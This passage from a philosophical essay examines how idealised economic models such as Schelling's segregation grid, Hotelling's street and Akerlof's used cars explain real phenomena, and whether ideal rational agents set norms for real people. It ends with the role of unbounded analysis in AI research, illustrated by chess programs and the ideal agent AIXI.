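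Sugden doubts that Schelling's checkerboard model isolates a cause in the way Mäki describes, because he thinks it more natural to say that Schelling made the grid up than that he reached it by removing things from a real city such as Norwich. Schelling wanted to say something about American cities. An isolationist who treats every assumption as a condition can only state the theorem that *if* people lived on a grid, came in exactly two colours and so on, their cities would be segregated.

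### Reasoning from the model world to a real one

Sugden describes three patterns of inference that Schelling could use to draw conclusions about the real world from his model. Let F be a set of causes, such as mild preferences about neighbours, and R a regularity, such as segregation. All three start from the premise that F causes R in the model world.

- Explanation: F operates in the real world and R occurs there, so there is reason to believe that F causes R there too.
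- Prediction: F operates in the real world, so there is reason to expect R.
- Abduction: R occurs in the real world, so there is reason to believe that F operates there.

None of these inferences is deductive, because the grid shows what mild preferences do under the conditions Schelling specified, and the conclusion is about places where all the other conditions differ. Sugden wrote in *How fictional accounts can explain* (2012) that he should have said the premises give only *some* reason to accept the conclusion.

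The jump in EntreMed's share price shows how abduction can go wrong. In the share model's world, the price jumps only when new facts become public. The jump therefore gave some reason to think that new facts about EntreMed's drugs had just come out, but the news had been public for months.

An economist can gain confidence in such an inference by changing the model and checking whether the result still holds. Schelling invited his readers to try boards of other shapes, and Sugden is fairly sure that triangles or hexagons would work as well as squares. But this only shows that the result holds in more models. Sugden relies on similarity to extend it to real cities. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and Pittsburgh will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. He suggests that Schelling's imaginary cities can support the same kind of inference,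 and asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the grid's. This comparison seems strained, because Cleveland and Baltimore share housing laws and mortgage lenders that the grid doesn't have.

Sugden calls a model world *credible* to the extent that we can understand it as a way the world could be, given what we know about the general laws governing events. He compares it to a realistic novel. A novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can call him Frank, make him 48 and put him in Ipswich, since he has to have some name, age and home town, but readers would object to the name Duck Bill Platypus. In the same way, a modeller can assume that a used car is worth exactly 50% more to buyers than to its owner, since it has to be worth something.

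A credible model's assumptions also have to fit with one another and with what people know about real causes. Sugden criticises models whose agents are hyper-rational in one situation and follow crude rules in another for no apparent reason. He compares this to someone in a novel acting out of character, and says the inconsistency makes him suspect the modeller picked the assumptions to get a particular result.

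### What a model shows to be possible

Some philosophers treat "hypothetical" or "as-if" models as a separate kind. To build one, a modeler assumes something nobody believes, for example that traders are perfectly rational, and works out what would follow. By contrast, a scale model of the solar system copies the arrangement of the planets, and a functional model relates one quantity to another, such as a planet's orbital period to its distance from the sun.

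Rappaport (1986), in *The Modal View and Defending Microeconomics*, used this idea to answer the complaint that economic theory is full of falsehoods. On the modal view, the sentence "firms maximise profits" in a theoretical model is true of the hypothetical firms it describes. When an economist applies the model to something real, such as the petrol market in Santa Cruz County, its sentences become claims about real people and may be false. However many applications failed, the theoretical model would still contain no falsehoods, though economists would lose interest in it. Rappaport says they lost interest in one model of industries with few sellers after George Stigler criticised its applications. The defence is almost too easy, since it would protect any consistent model, however useless, by placing all the risk of error in the application.

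Rappaport also distinguishes hypothetical things, which would exist if certain conditions held, from ideal objects such as frictionless surfaces, which could not exist according to accepted theory. A monopoly is hypothetical and could easily exist. So could people with mild preferences, which makes Schelling's coins a good answer to the claim that segregation *must* come from official policy or strong prejudice. An instantly informed agent seems to be an ideal object, because reading and reasoning take time. The share model can still refute the claim that it is logically impossible for a price to move without a trade, but it can't show that any actual market could work that way.

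Rohwer and Rice (2013) argue in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* that even an impossible model can be useful. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game. Animals competing with members of their own species often hold back instead of fighting to the death, and in the early 1970s biologists commonly explained this restraint as good for the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to know whether natural selection acting only on individuals could produce the same restraint.

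In the game, Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, while Doves put on a display and retreat if attacked. Suppose the prize adds 2 to an animal's reproductive success and an injury subtracts 6. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each gets ½ × (2 − 6) = −2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 1 each. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, and the mixture is stable when a third of the animals are Hawks. A Hawk then averages ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 2 = ⅔, and a Dove averages ⅔ × 1 = ⅔. With random pairing, only one contest in nine is between two Hawks, so serious fights are rare even though no animal is holding back for the good of the species.

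The Hawk-Dove game has an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and winning a contest translates perfectly into offspring. Rohwer and Rice argue that selection works like this in no real population, even roughly. They call this "hypothetical pattern idealisation", in which modellers invent a case to investigate a pattern found across very different systems, without trying to describe what produced it in any of them. Such a model can be *explanatory* without being an *explanation*. Understanding the game gives someone good reason to believe that restraint is compatible with individual selection, which helps them find out why real animals hold back. The invented case must still be relevant to the real one, but Rohwer and Rice think no single kind of connection works for every model.

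Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, give an account that depends even more on judgement. They suggest that part of what economists know consists of cases, and that a model is a "theoretical case" on an equal footing with data and experiments. An analyst valuing a new drug company could compare it with both the share model and EntreMed and decide which it resembles more. They say, in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why economics is case-based*, that models cannot be wrong on this approach as long as the mathematics is correct. The analyst still has to work out which resemblances matter. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, objects that their account emphasises similarity and overlooks idealisation. He proposes treating models as arguments, which would let a critic ask which premise is false of the new company and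 whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Whether there is a model world at all

Rappaport says that we can talk about a model world without claiming that it exists. Someone can truly describe the forest fire that would break out in the Santa Cruz Mountains under certain conditions, even though there is no fire.

Philosophers still disagree about what modellers are doing when they talk this way. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Roman Frigg think that the modeller describes an imaginary system, as a novelist does, finds out what is true of it, and then compares it with the real system being studied. Arnon Levy and Adam Toon think that modellers imagine things about the real system itself, as someone might imagine their own sister as prime minister, and so don't need an imaginary one.

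When an analyst applies the share model to EntreMed, on the indirect account she works out how an invented share would respond to old news, then claims that EntreMed's shares are similar in certain respects, which she has to specify. A false assumption is then a difference between the invented share and EntreMed's shares. On the direct account, she imagines that EntreMed's actual shareholders are instantly informed and concludes that the newspaper article would not have moved the price. She then has to decide how much of what she imagined is true, and any false assumption is a mistake about EntreMed itself.

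Godfrey-Smith and Frigg need to explain how a real share can resemble one that doesn't exist. Levy and Toon have a different problem with the share model, because its company, drug and regulator are all invented, so there is no real target to imagine anything about. Toon compares models like this to stories about invented characters. This lets him say that we learn from them, but he then needs more than one account to cover all models.

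Whichever account is right, the analyst can't use the result until she finds out whether EntreMed's investors had absorbed the earlier reports. Alexandrova and Northcott make a similar point in *Progress in Economics* about theories of how models represent the world. A model can match a situation in many ways and still miss the processes that matter, so someone can know how it represents the world without knowing when to rely on it.

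### Whether similarity is enough

Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, argues that Sugden relies on a similarity between model cities and real cities that doesn't exist. People can generalise from some pieces of copper to others because all copper belongs to one natural kind, but model cities and real cities don't form a natural kind. They are also utterly different causally, because real neighbours cause each other to move, whereas a model can at best represent this.

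He thinks the step from model to reality is always abductive, and that abduction produces risky hypotheses, not generalisations. If mild preferences lead to segregation in a model, a segregated city may be a city of people with mild preferences. But other models may produce the same pattern from discrimination by landlords or differences in income. To choose between these explanations, someone has to check which of the conditions the city meets and rule out the alternatives. The same is true of EntreMed, where the rival hypothesis was that a front-page story had drawn attention to old news.

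Sugden had already suggested in 2012 that scientific explanation may consist only of finding similarities between models and the world. He accepts that people will judge similarity differently and thinks that whether something counts as an explanation is ultimately a psychological matter. In his view, a group of researchers earns trust by discovering unexpected regularities that turn out to be predictable. This is a reasonable test of a whole field, but it doesn't help someone with one model and two rival explanations of the same price.

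Cartwright (2009), in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, objects for a different reason. She argues that models of parallel worlds generally still serve to isolate causes, but often do so badly. Economics has few basic principles, so modellers must add many structural assumptions to derive anything interesting. The result then depends on assumptions that are plainly false of the target, and she says extending it to a real case "seems a bad bet". If the cause in the model has no stable capacity, a credible model world can't make up for that lack.

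Cartwright and Sugden disagree about Schelling's model. Cartwright cites a variant in which people always want more integration and don't mind whether they are in the majority, and the outcome depends on the shape of the space. Sugden answers that these preferences are completely different from Schelling's, and that with Schelling's own preferences neighbourhoods become segregated on every kind of space. He seems to be right, but Cartwright's warning applies to the share model. A small commission hardly changes the price, but charging traders to read the trial result may leave it at 50, so the whole result depends on the structural assumption that information is free.

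### Spectrum auctions and open formulae

Alexandrova and Northcott looked for an answer in the auctions of radio-frequency licences that governments were starting to hold in the 1990s, where economists had to make theory work. Some governments ran them badly. In New Zealand, a student won a licence for a small-town television station by bidding $5, and paid nothing because the rules charged the winner the second-highest bid and nobody else had bid. The United States held seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 that raised $20 billion, and the press called this a triumph for game theory.

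Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the models could not have justified the design of the American spectrum auctions. The models assumed perfectly rational bidders with no limits on their budgets, and hardly any covered the sale of more than one item. The government was selling thousands of licences to companies that had never bid for spectrum before. Nobody knew how to work out the results under more realistic assumptions. Theoretical arguments also conflicted. Open bidding lets companies see what their rivals think a licence is worth, which makes them less afraid of overpaying, but it also makes collusion easier.

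The designers relied heavily on laboratory experiments, many of them by Charles Plott's team at Caltech. The experimenters found that some bidders stayed in just to push up the price for a competitor, and that the resulting bubble was bigger when people could tell, even from the click of a key, who was still bidding. The effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and on the software, so the team tested them together and paid students to look for ways to wreck the auction.

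Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that a model can work as an *open formula* of the form "in situation x, feature F causes behaviour B", with x left blank. "In situation x, open bidding stops winners from overpaying" is not a claim about any auction until someone specifies the conditions that x stands for. Those conditions need not be the model's assumptions. The auction designers knew, for example, that real bidders lacked the rationality the models required, so they added rules to push bidders towards the behaviour they wanted. The completed formula needs its own test, because deriving it in the model does not show that it is true.

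They also say that nobody could have picked the winning design by judging credibility, since nobody's background knowledge was good enough. At most, such judgments can help decide which hypotheses to test. Sugden could accept much of this, because he treats credibility as neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain something. However, auction designers could choose the conditions and run the trial again, which most economists cannot do. Economists studying housing in Detroit, for example, cannot rerun its history.

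The share model is easy to read as an open formula. Someone might fill it in as "for shares that at least ten analysts follow, a regulator's decision moves the price to within 3% of its new settled level in ten minutes". An economist can test this claim against past announcements without deciding whether it is credible that traders are informed instantly.

### How a false model could explain anything

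In 2012, Reiss described an "explanation paradox", three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true: economic models are false, they still explain, and only true accounts explain. His example was Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of two competing sellers. In a simple version, customers are spread evenly along a street 100 metres long and go to the nearer seller. If the sellers stand at 25 and 75 metres, each gets half the customers. The first can increase their share to 60% by moving to 45 metres. The second then has the same reason to move inwards, so they end up side by side in the middle. Many people feel that this explains why competing products are so alike, although no market consists of two sellers on a line.

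Sugden rejects the claim that only true accounts explain. He thinks a fiction can explain a real pattern by producing a similar one, especially when it is surprising that such a simple model can do this. Isolationists deny that the model is false, because it may accurately describe one mechanism among many. Sugden replies that saying Hotelling's mechanism operates in real markets only repeats the claim that the model explains them.

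Alexandrova and Northcott (2013), in *It's just a feeling*, reject the claim that economic models explain, and say we should distrust our intuitions that they do. Hoyningen-Huene similarly holds that a model never directly explains a particular case, but can provide the sketch of an explanation, which someone then has to develop and test against its rivals. Çevik (2025) uses the model of perfect competition and a model of regional economies to argue that economic models can also show how things actually happen.

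The EntreMed case supports those who distrust the feeling of having understood. The explanation that the price jumped that Monday because news came out is wrong, or at least leaves out the main thing, which is why investors ignored the same news in the autumn and paid seven times as much for the shares in the spring. Yet the explanation sounds satisfying, and the share model makes it more so.

### Whether ideal agents are credible

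The agents in Sugden's other main example, George Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars, are ideal in some ways. They maximise expected utility, but only a car's owner knows how good it is. A car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and quality is spread evenly from worthless upwards. If the price is 1,000, owners offer only cars worth up to 1,000 to them. Those cars are worth 500 on average to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1,000. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold. Sugden finds this world credible, and says that most economists regard expected utility as a well-grounded generalisation about people.

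Economists will not all agree on how closely a model resembles the real world. Sugden imagines two economists looking at a model in which rational choice produces a familiar pattern. One believes that people mostly choose as the theory says, and the other believes that they rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. The first will find the model more realistic and be more impressed by it. Since they disagree about how people choose, finding another model with the same result should not change the second economist's mind.

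Instantly informed agents are harder to believe in than agents with consistent preferences. A person could have consistent preferences, and many people probably do over a narrow range of choices, but nobody could read a trial report in no time. Traders who all know that everyone else has done so are even harder to believe in. The share model does well on Sugden's other requirement, because its traders are ideal in every respect and its assumptions fit together. If the traders read more slowly, they would be closer to real people, but they would still work out flawlessly what faster traders know. That would be the kind of arbitrary mixture Sugden objects to unless the modeller could give a reason for it.

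The inference also depends on the role that the instantly informed traders play in it. If they are one of the causes F, Sugden's patterns of explanation and prediction both fail, because they require F to operate in the real world, where no trader is instantly informed. Abduction also fails, because the economist would have to conclude from a jump in a share price that such traders exist. The economist could instead treat them as a background feature of the model, like Schelling's grid, and say that the real cause is competition among people who read the news quickly. But that competition plays no part in the derivation of 80, in which the price can move without anyone buying anything. To support the claim, the economist would need another model in which some traders read the news before others, or evidence from a real market about who bought, when, and at what price.

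## The view that the ideal agent sets a standard for real ones

On the normative reading, the ideal agent shows how people ought to believe and choose. An economist who uses the share model this way does not need to know who bought, when, or at what price. If a holder sells at 55 after the good trial result, the mismatch with the model is the holder's mistake, and the holder has given away 25. If a survey found that most holders did the same, it would show only that the mistake is common.

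Nobody thinks that people reach this standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two reasons for setting it so high anyway. The first is that a theory of rationality could begin with agents who have no limits and add limits later, just as physics teachers begin with frictionless surfaces and add friction later. The second is that people can respond to a situation better or worse, so it makes sense to ask what the best response would be. Someone who sees a child fall off a pier and freezes for a moment responds less well than someone who acts at once, even if every real person would feel some panic.

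The usual objection to this view is that "ought" implies "can". Checking 140 logically independent beliefs for contradictions by brute force requires going through 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years, so it can hardly be anyone's duty. But we can grade people against a standard without claiming they have a duty to meet it. Full marks are still the top score in an exam nobody could finish, and an adult who checks some beliefs for contradictions does better than a child who checks hardly any.

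### A ceiling on performance

The standard is easiest to defend when nobody has to imitate the ideal agent. Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, treats the ideal agent's performance as an upper bound on anyone else's. Researchers can use this bound to work out what a piece of information is worth and how much people could improve.

Her example is the choice of whether to take an umbrella. In an illustration with invented figures, it rains on 30% of days, getting soaked costs £10 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs £2. Without a forecast, an ideal agent always takes the umbrella, at an average cost of 0.7 × £2 = £1.40 a day, because leaving it at home would cost 0.3 × £10 = £3. With a forecast that predicts rain on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, the agent takes the umbrella only when rain is forecast, so it carries the umbrella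 needlessly on 14% of all days and gets soaked on 3%. The average cost falls to 0.14 × £2 + 0.03 × £10 = £0.58, which makes the forecast worth £0.82 a day.

If real people with the same forecast lose £1 a day on average, a clearer display or better training could save them at most 42p of that. Saving more would require a better forecast. This limit assumes that the probabilities are right and that everyone has the same information, since someone who also looks at the sky might lose less.

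Critics often object that nobody can agree on the utilities, and Hullman replies that researchers can try several. If a soaking costs only £4, an agent without a forecast should leave the umbrella at home, but the forecast is still worth 80p. She adds that anyone who judges decisions good or bad has assumed some goal, and that many studies of people making decisions with AI help never make that goal clear.

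### Norms and simplifications

Knowing the ideal standard does not help someone decide what to do today. Many decision theorists also want to offer guidance, as do formal epistemologists, who study belief with mathematical tools such as probability. But some of their assumptions look more like simplifications made for convenience than requirements that real people must meet. On a rival account, both fields build idealised models, much as economists and physicists do. Such a model needs an interpretation and a domain where it applies, which Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, identifies as two elements of all modelling.

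Musgrave's scheme gives three reasons for making a false assumption, and Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, adds a fourth, which is that the assumption describes how things ought to be. An economist may assume transitive preferences because violations are negligible, whereas a philosopher may assume them because preferences *ought* to be transitive. The equations can be the same in both cases, so Roussos thinks a model needs a "key", like the key to a map, that specifies which of its features apply to real people and which are side effects of the mathematics.

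Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, sort the axioms of expected utility in this way, using a distinction from the philosopher Mark Colyvan. They think only transitivity can confidently be called a norm. Independence is disputed. Completeness and continuity are usually simplifications, because someone may reasonably find two options impossible to compare, and nobody has a duty to hold infinitely fine-grained preferences.

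This makes it hard to explain how the model can guide anyone. In an ordinary argument, such as "you ought to live healthily, and that requires exercise, so you ought to exercise", the conclusion is only as good as the premises. A decision model has premises that its users know are false. Beck and Jahn argue that it doesn't help to call these premises close enough to the truth, because "close enough" means close enough to give good advice, and people use the model because they don't yet know what good advice would be.

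They propose that a model extends judgements that people have already justified in some other way. Someone starts from choices they are sure about, finds a model that reproduces those choices from a few assumptions, and follows the model where they are unsure. One of their examples is a study in which Bleichrodt and colleagues asked people to rank treatments that offered extra years of life, some for certain and others with a risk of immediate death. The researchers fitted cumulative prospect theory to each person's answers, then derived an expected-utility model of how that person *should* have ranked the treatments.

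Roussos objects that success with familiar cases doesn't justify trusting a model in new ones. Critics made the same objection to Friedman's reliance on past predictions. Another problem is that some people are sure of both their choices in the £2,400 and £2,500 gambles, even though the two choices together violate independence. No expected-utility model reproduces both, so an adviser has to overrule one of them or use a different model, and needs a reason other than fit for doing so.

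Simplifications can also produce results that look like discoveries about rationality. Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. In 1983, as Roussos recounts, William Gehrlein used simulations to show that such cycles become more likely as the electorate grows, and some people worried that democracy might be irrational. But Gehrlein had assumed that every possible ranking of the options was equally likely. Christian List later proved that, given suitable systematic departures from this assumption, however slight, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows. *Robustness and the distinctive properties of epistemic ideals* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who wants robust norms for belief has to check that results about ideal believers also hold in other settings.

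### Logical omniscience

A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical truth, is equally confident of any two logically equivalent claims, and is never more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it (if A entails B, then p(A) ≤ p(B)). These conditions follow from the standard way of representing beliefs as probabilities.

Meeting the ideal agent's standard sometimes looks like a duty. In an example that Roussos quotes, Yasho thinks Sonya is more likely to be both an accountant and a political activist than to be an accountant. He has made a mistake, and would probably correct it if a friend pointed it out. But the same standard also covers logical consequences that nobody has found. Mathematicians did not know for more than three centuries whether Fermat's last theorem was true, and Roussos thinks it plainly wrong to call them irrational for that.

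Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires logical omniscience and that our ordinary judgements about who is rational support this. Someone who agrees can say that the mathematicians fell short of ideal rationality but don't deserve blame.

Roussos says a modeller can treat the requirement of omniscience as a side effect. The modeller may hold that people should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything they *know* to entail it, and then assume, for simplicity, that they know every entailment. Together, this norm and the simplifying assumption make the agent omniscient. The assumption does little harm when the question is what a regulator will decide, but it makes the model useless for working out how confident to be in an unproved theorem. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, also declines to treat omniscience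 as a norm, and compares omniscient knowers to the idealisations in scientific models.

Suppose that in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, one mathematician gave it a 95% chance of being true because extensive searches had found no counterexample, and another was certain of it because of a dream. The dreamer's belief matched the ideal agent's exactly, but the other mathematician had reasoned better. So even if Smithies is right about ideal rationality, closeness to the ideal agent's beliefs is a poor measure of how well someone thinks.

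### Whether to imitate the ideal agent

In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson (2024) denies that decision theory is a guide to action. He thinks it describes what someone would do with our information and preferences but without our computational limits. The description is useful because it helps explain how real people behave when the differences between them and the ideal decider are small enough to ignore. He says we should not try to be more like ideal deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only for someone without our limits.

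His example in *Ties* (2024) is David, who is buying a $5 can of chickpeas. One can has a tiny dent and another a slightly faded label, and each flaw might raise the chance that the food is bad by one in a million. An ideal decider would see at once which can was best and take it. David would have to spend time comparing them to avoid an expected loss of 0.0005 cents, so he should take the nearest can that isn't badly damaged. He should still open a carton of eggs before buying it, because cracks are more common and checking is easy.

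The ideal decider may still help explain what David does. If the shop doubles the price of his usual brand, he and an ideal decider will probably both buy another, so David's slower thinking hardly matters in explaining why the brand's sales fell.

A defender of the normative reading could count the effort of comparing cans as part of the outcome, so that taking the nearest one has the highest expected utility. This is a better defense than saying that expected utility is a test of choices, not a method for making them. That test would count David's purchase as a mistake unless he happened to pick the best can, and Weatherson thinks it obvious that David may take any of them.

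Some agents may be too idealised to serve as a standard for anyone. Alexander (2012), in *Why the angels cannot choose*, shows that under one arguably natural set of constraints on its preferences, an ideal agent must be indifferent among whole families of goods and so cannot choose among them, though it could presumably still pick one at random. A person who preferred one of those goods to another would depart from the standard, and it seems more sensible to reject the constraints than to criticise that person. Alexander concludes that philosophers need to specify which idealising assumptions they make, and that beyond some degree of idealisation the concept of choice itself starts to lose its meaning.

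### Professor Procrastinate

People who shouldn't copy an ideal agent might still be wise to take its advice. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter illustrated the difference with Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone else will write a decent one. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome.

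Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. An ideal version of the professor would accept, because he would then write the review. But if the actual professor has only a 10% chance of finishing, accepting is worth 1 on average and declining is worth 6, so an ideal adviser would tell him to decline. Accepting would be better only if his chance were above 60%. Jackson and Pargetter likewise concluded that he ought to decline, although he also ought to accept *and write*.

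Many people feel that this lets the professor off too lightly. He is able to write the review, yet he treats his laziness as something outside his control. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, places him among cases of apparent irrationality, irresponsibility or bad faith. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes this worry seriously but rejects a blanket ban on using predictions about oneself in deciding. It argues that the standards that would govern a fully rational and strong-willed person still have some force for everyone else. The professor may therefore be right to decline the review and still deserve criticism for the laziness that gives him reason to decline.

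Advice is less helpful when someone lacks computing power. In an example adapted from Weatherson, a contestant can win £100 by correctly announcing whether a long logical formula is true in every possible case, and can pay £5 to have a computer check it. An ideal agent would announce the right answer at once. An ideal adviser would tell the contestant what to announce, but no such adviser is available. Guessing wins about £50 on average and paying for the computer leaves £95, so the contestant should pay. Useful advice would have to recommend a *procedure* the contestant can carry out.

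### Building the limits in

Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, moves towards real agents by removing idealisations one at a time. He begins with an agent who knows exactly what each option would lead to and chooses the one with the highest utility. He then drops the assumption of full information, and the agent maximises expected utility instead. The two rules agree whenever the agent is certain, so the second generalises the first.

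Weirich then limits how many considerations the agent can process without effort. This agent can save work by looking only at an option's consequences, meaning whatever would happen if the agent took that option but would not happen if it took some other one. In his example, John cares only about being healthy and wise. He will be healthy only if he exercises, but he will be wise either way. If health is worth 5 to him and wisdom 8, exercising is worth 13 and not exercising is worth 8. John can leave out wisdom and compare 5 with 0, which gives the same ranking.

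Weirich holds that when real people fail to maximise utility, their choice is irrational unless they have a good excuse, which they often do. They may be unable to find the best option, or the decision may not be worth the effort. He keeps the ideal agent as the standard and makes allowances for real people. But even his limited agent finds out without effort which considerations are relevant, and that is often the hardest part of a real decision.

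The economist Herbert Simon started with limited agents instead. He argued that people *satisfice*, which means that they search until they find something good enough and then stop. Suppose someone is selling a car, each potential buyer is equally likely to offer any amount from £2,000 to £3,000, and finding each buyer costs £20. The seller takes the first offer that reaches a fixed threshold:

| Threshold | Average price | Average number of buyers | Left after costs |
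|---|---|---|---|
| None (take the first offer) | £2,500 | 1 | £2,480 |
| £2,500 | £2,750 | 2 | £2,710 |
| £2,800 | £2,900 | 5 | £2,800 |
| £2,990 | £2,995 | 100 | £995 |

An ideal agent who could find buyers at no cost would hold out for almost £3,000. A real seller, who pays £20 to find each buyer, would end up with much less by copying that than by taking the first offer. The real seller's best threshold is £2,800, because one more buyer has a 20% chance of beating it, by £100 on average, and that expected gain of £20 equals the cost of finding the buyer.

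Some psychologists have reported that people who try to maximise are less happy than satisficers and end up with higher salaries but less satisfying jobs. Weatherson is cautious about these findings because another way of dividing the two groups shows no difference. The argument from search costs doesn't depend on the findings.

The seller with the £2,800 threshold is satisficing, but is also doing as well as possible given the cost of finding buyers. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, applies the same idea to thinking. Researchers specify the problem, the mental operations available to a person and what each one costs. They then look for the procedure h with the highest value of:

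expected utility of the choice that h leads to − expected cost of running h

That procedure replaces the ideal agent as the standard. One reason is that maximising expected utility and updating beliefs on new evidence are both computationally intractable in general, as *Bounded Rationality* notes, so people with limited resources could not follow the original standard even if they tried. But under the new standard, a researcher can make almost any behaviour look sensible by supposing that the alternative would have taken too much time or computation. That supposition needs independent support, for example from how long people take over similar problems.

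### Deciding how much to think

The seller might also wonder whether working out the £2,800 threshold is worth the effort. In 1921, Frank Knight discussed a boy picking berries who doesn't calculate the utility of each one, and remarked that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

John Conlisk described the difficulty in 1996. If an agent facing a problem P takes into account the time and effort of thinking about it, the agent has a new problem, F(P), which is to find the best way of deciding. But solving F(P) takes thought too, so the agent should apparently consider F(F(P)), and so on without end. Conlisk suggested that we can ignore the later problems because they are so convoluted. Weatherson finds this unsatisfying, because F(F(P)) may be harder than P, and a problem that is convoluted to state can still make a difference. Some economists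 have used the regress as a reason to ignore the time and effort of thinking. Others have concluded that theories of optimal choice have reached their limit, and that researchers should find out by experiment how people actually cope.

Weatherson answers that a rational agent has to *follow* the best procedure but does not have to work out that it is the best. The seller meets the standard by habitually refusing offers below £2,800, just as the boy can pick berries sensibly without drawing a graph. Any theory of rationality has to let people follow some rules without first consulting another rule, because otherwise nobody could begin.

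That leaves the question of why the standard should be F(P) and not P itself. Weatherson borrows Conlisk's joke about economists on Mars, whose models contain agents who know every observable fact but have trouble calculating. Human economists would tell them that real agents also lack information. The Martians could reply that modelling this starts a regress, since agents also lack information about how best to handle their lack of information. Human economists would not accept that as a reason to ignore ignorance, and Weatherson thinks they should not accept the same argument for ignoring the time and effort that thinking takes.

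His solution works better for judging people than for advising them. An observer can say that a seller who habitually refuses £2,700 is doing the right thing, but telling a seller without that habit to follow the best procedure doesn't help her work out which offers to refuse. Miles Kimball, whom Weatherson discusses, suggests two methods she could use. She could think carefully, once in a long while, about how much thought to give a kind of decision that comes up often, or she could optimise within a simpler picture of the situation. Weatherson prefers the second method for David, who can treat every undamaged can as safe, knowing that this is not strictly true, and save his attention for the eggs.

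## The view that agents with unlimited computing power clarify problems in AI

Some AI researchers first ask how a program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, before considering whether the method would be practical. *Unbounded analysis*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), defends this approach with the maxim that anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what solving it involves.

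The method is meant to state the problem more clearly, not to predict what any machine will do. It therefore relies on only a modest claim about real systems, which is that whatever is confusing in the ideal case will also be confusing in the real one.

### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

The article's main example is chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe discussed a famous automaton that appeared to play the game. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent can do as he likes. Poe concluded that a mind must be controlling the automaton. A man was indeed hiding inside, but Poe was wrong that no machine could play chess.

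Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed how a machine could choose a move without predicting the opponent's reply. It could examine every legal reply, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. These games are finite because a rule ends the game as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position as a win, draw or loss and works backwards. Suppose one White move lets Black choose between a draw and a loss, while another leaves Black only losing replies. White should play the second move, because Black would take the draw after the first.

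Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine checking a million of these possible games a second would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. He therefore turned to programs that look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions approximately, for example by counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1.

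In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine used 480 special chips and searched an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed selected lines further. It scored positions on about 8,000 features. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team spent most of the time before the rematch designing and tuning this scoring, which a perfect player would not need.

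Shannon's perfect player showed that the purpose of a scoring rule is to stand in for the rest of the search. Poe had no idea of that search, so he could not have set out to improve a scoring rule. But the perfect player did not indicate when a machine would beat a champion, and it revealed little about how one would.

Still, chess is only one example, and the view's defenders chose it knowing how it turned out. Shannon also mentions a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a human opponent's lone king. This machine refuted Poe's argument decades before Shannon's paper. *Unbounded analysis* accepts that Poe might have found his mistake by trying to build something, but argues that writing formulas on a whiteboard could have been quicker.

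### How AIXI chooses

In 2000, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that, unlike a chess program, has to learn the rules of its world. In each round t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by the final round, m.

AIXI begins by considering every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more. Ray Solomonoff had proposed this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences, a method now called Solomonoff induction. Adding up the weighted predictions of all the environments gives a single mixture, ξ:

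ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = the sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Here ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability that environment ν produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions. AIXI then chooses:

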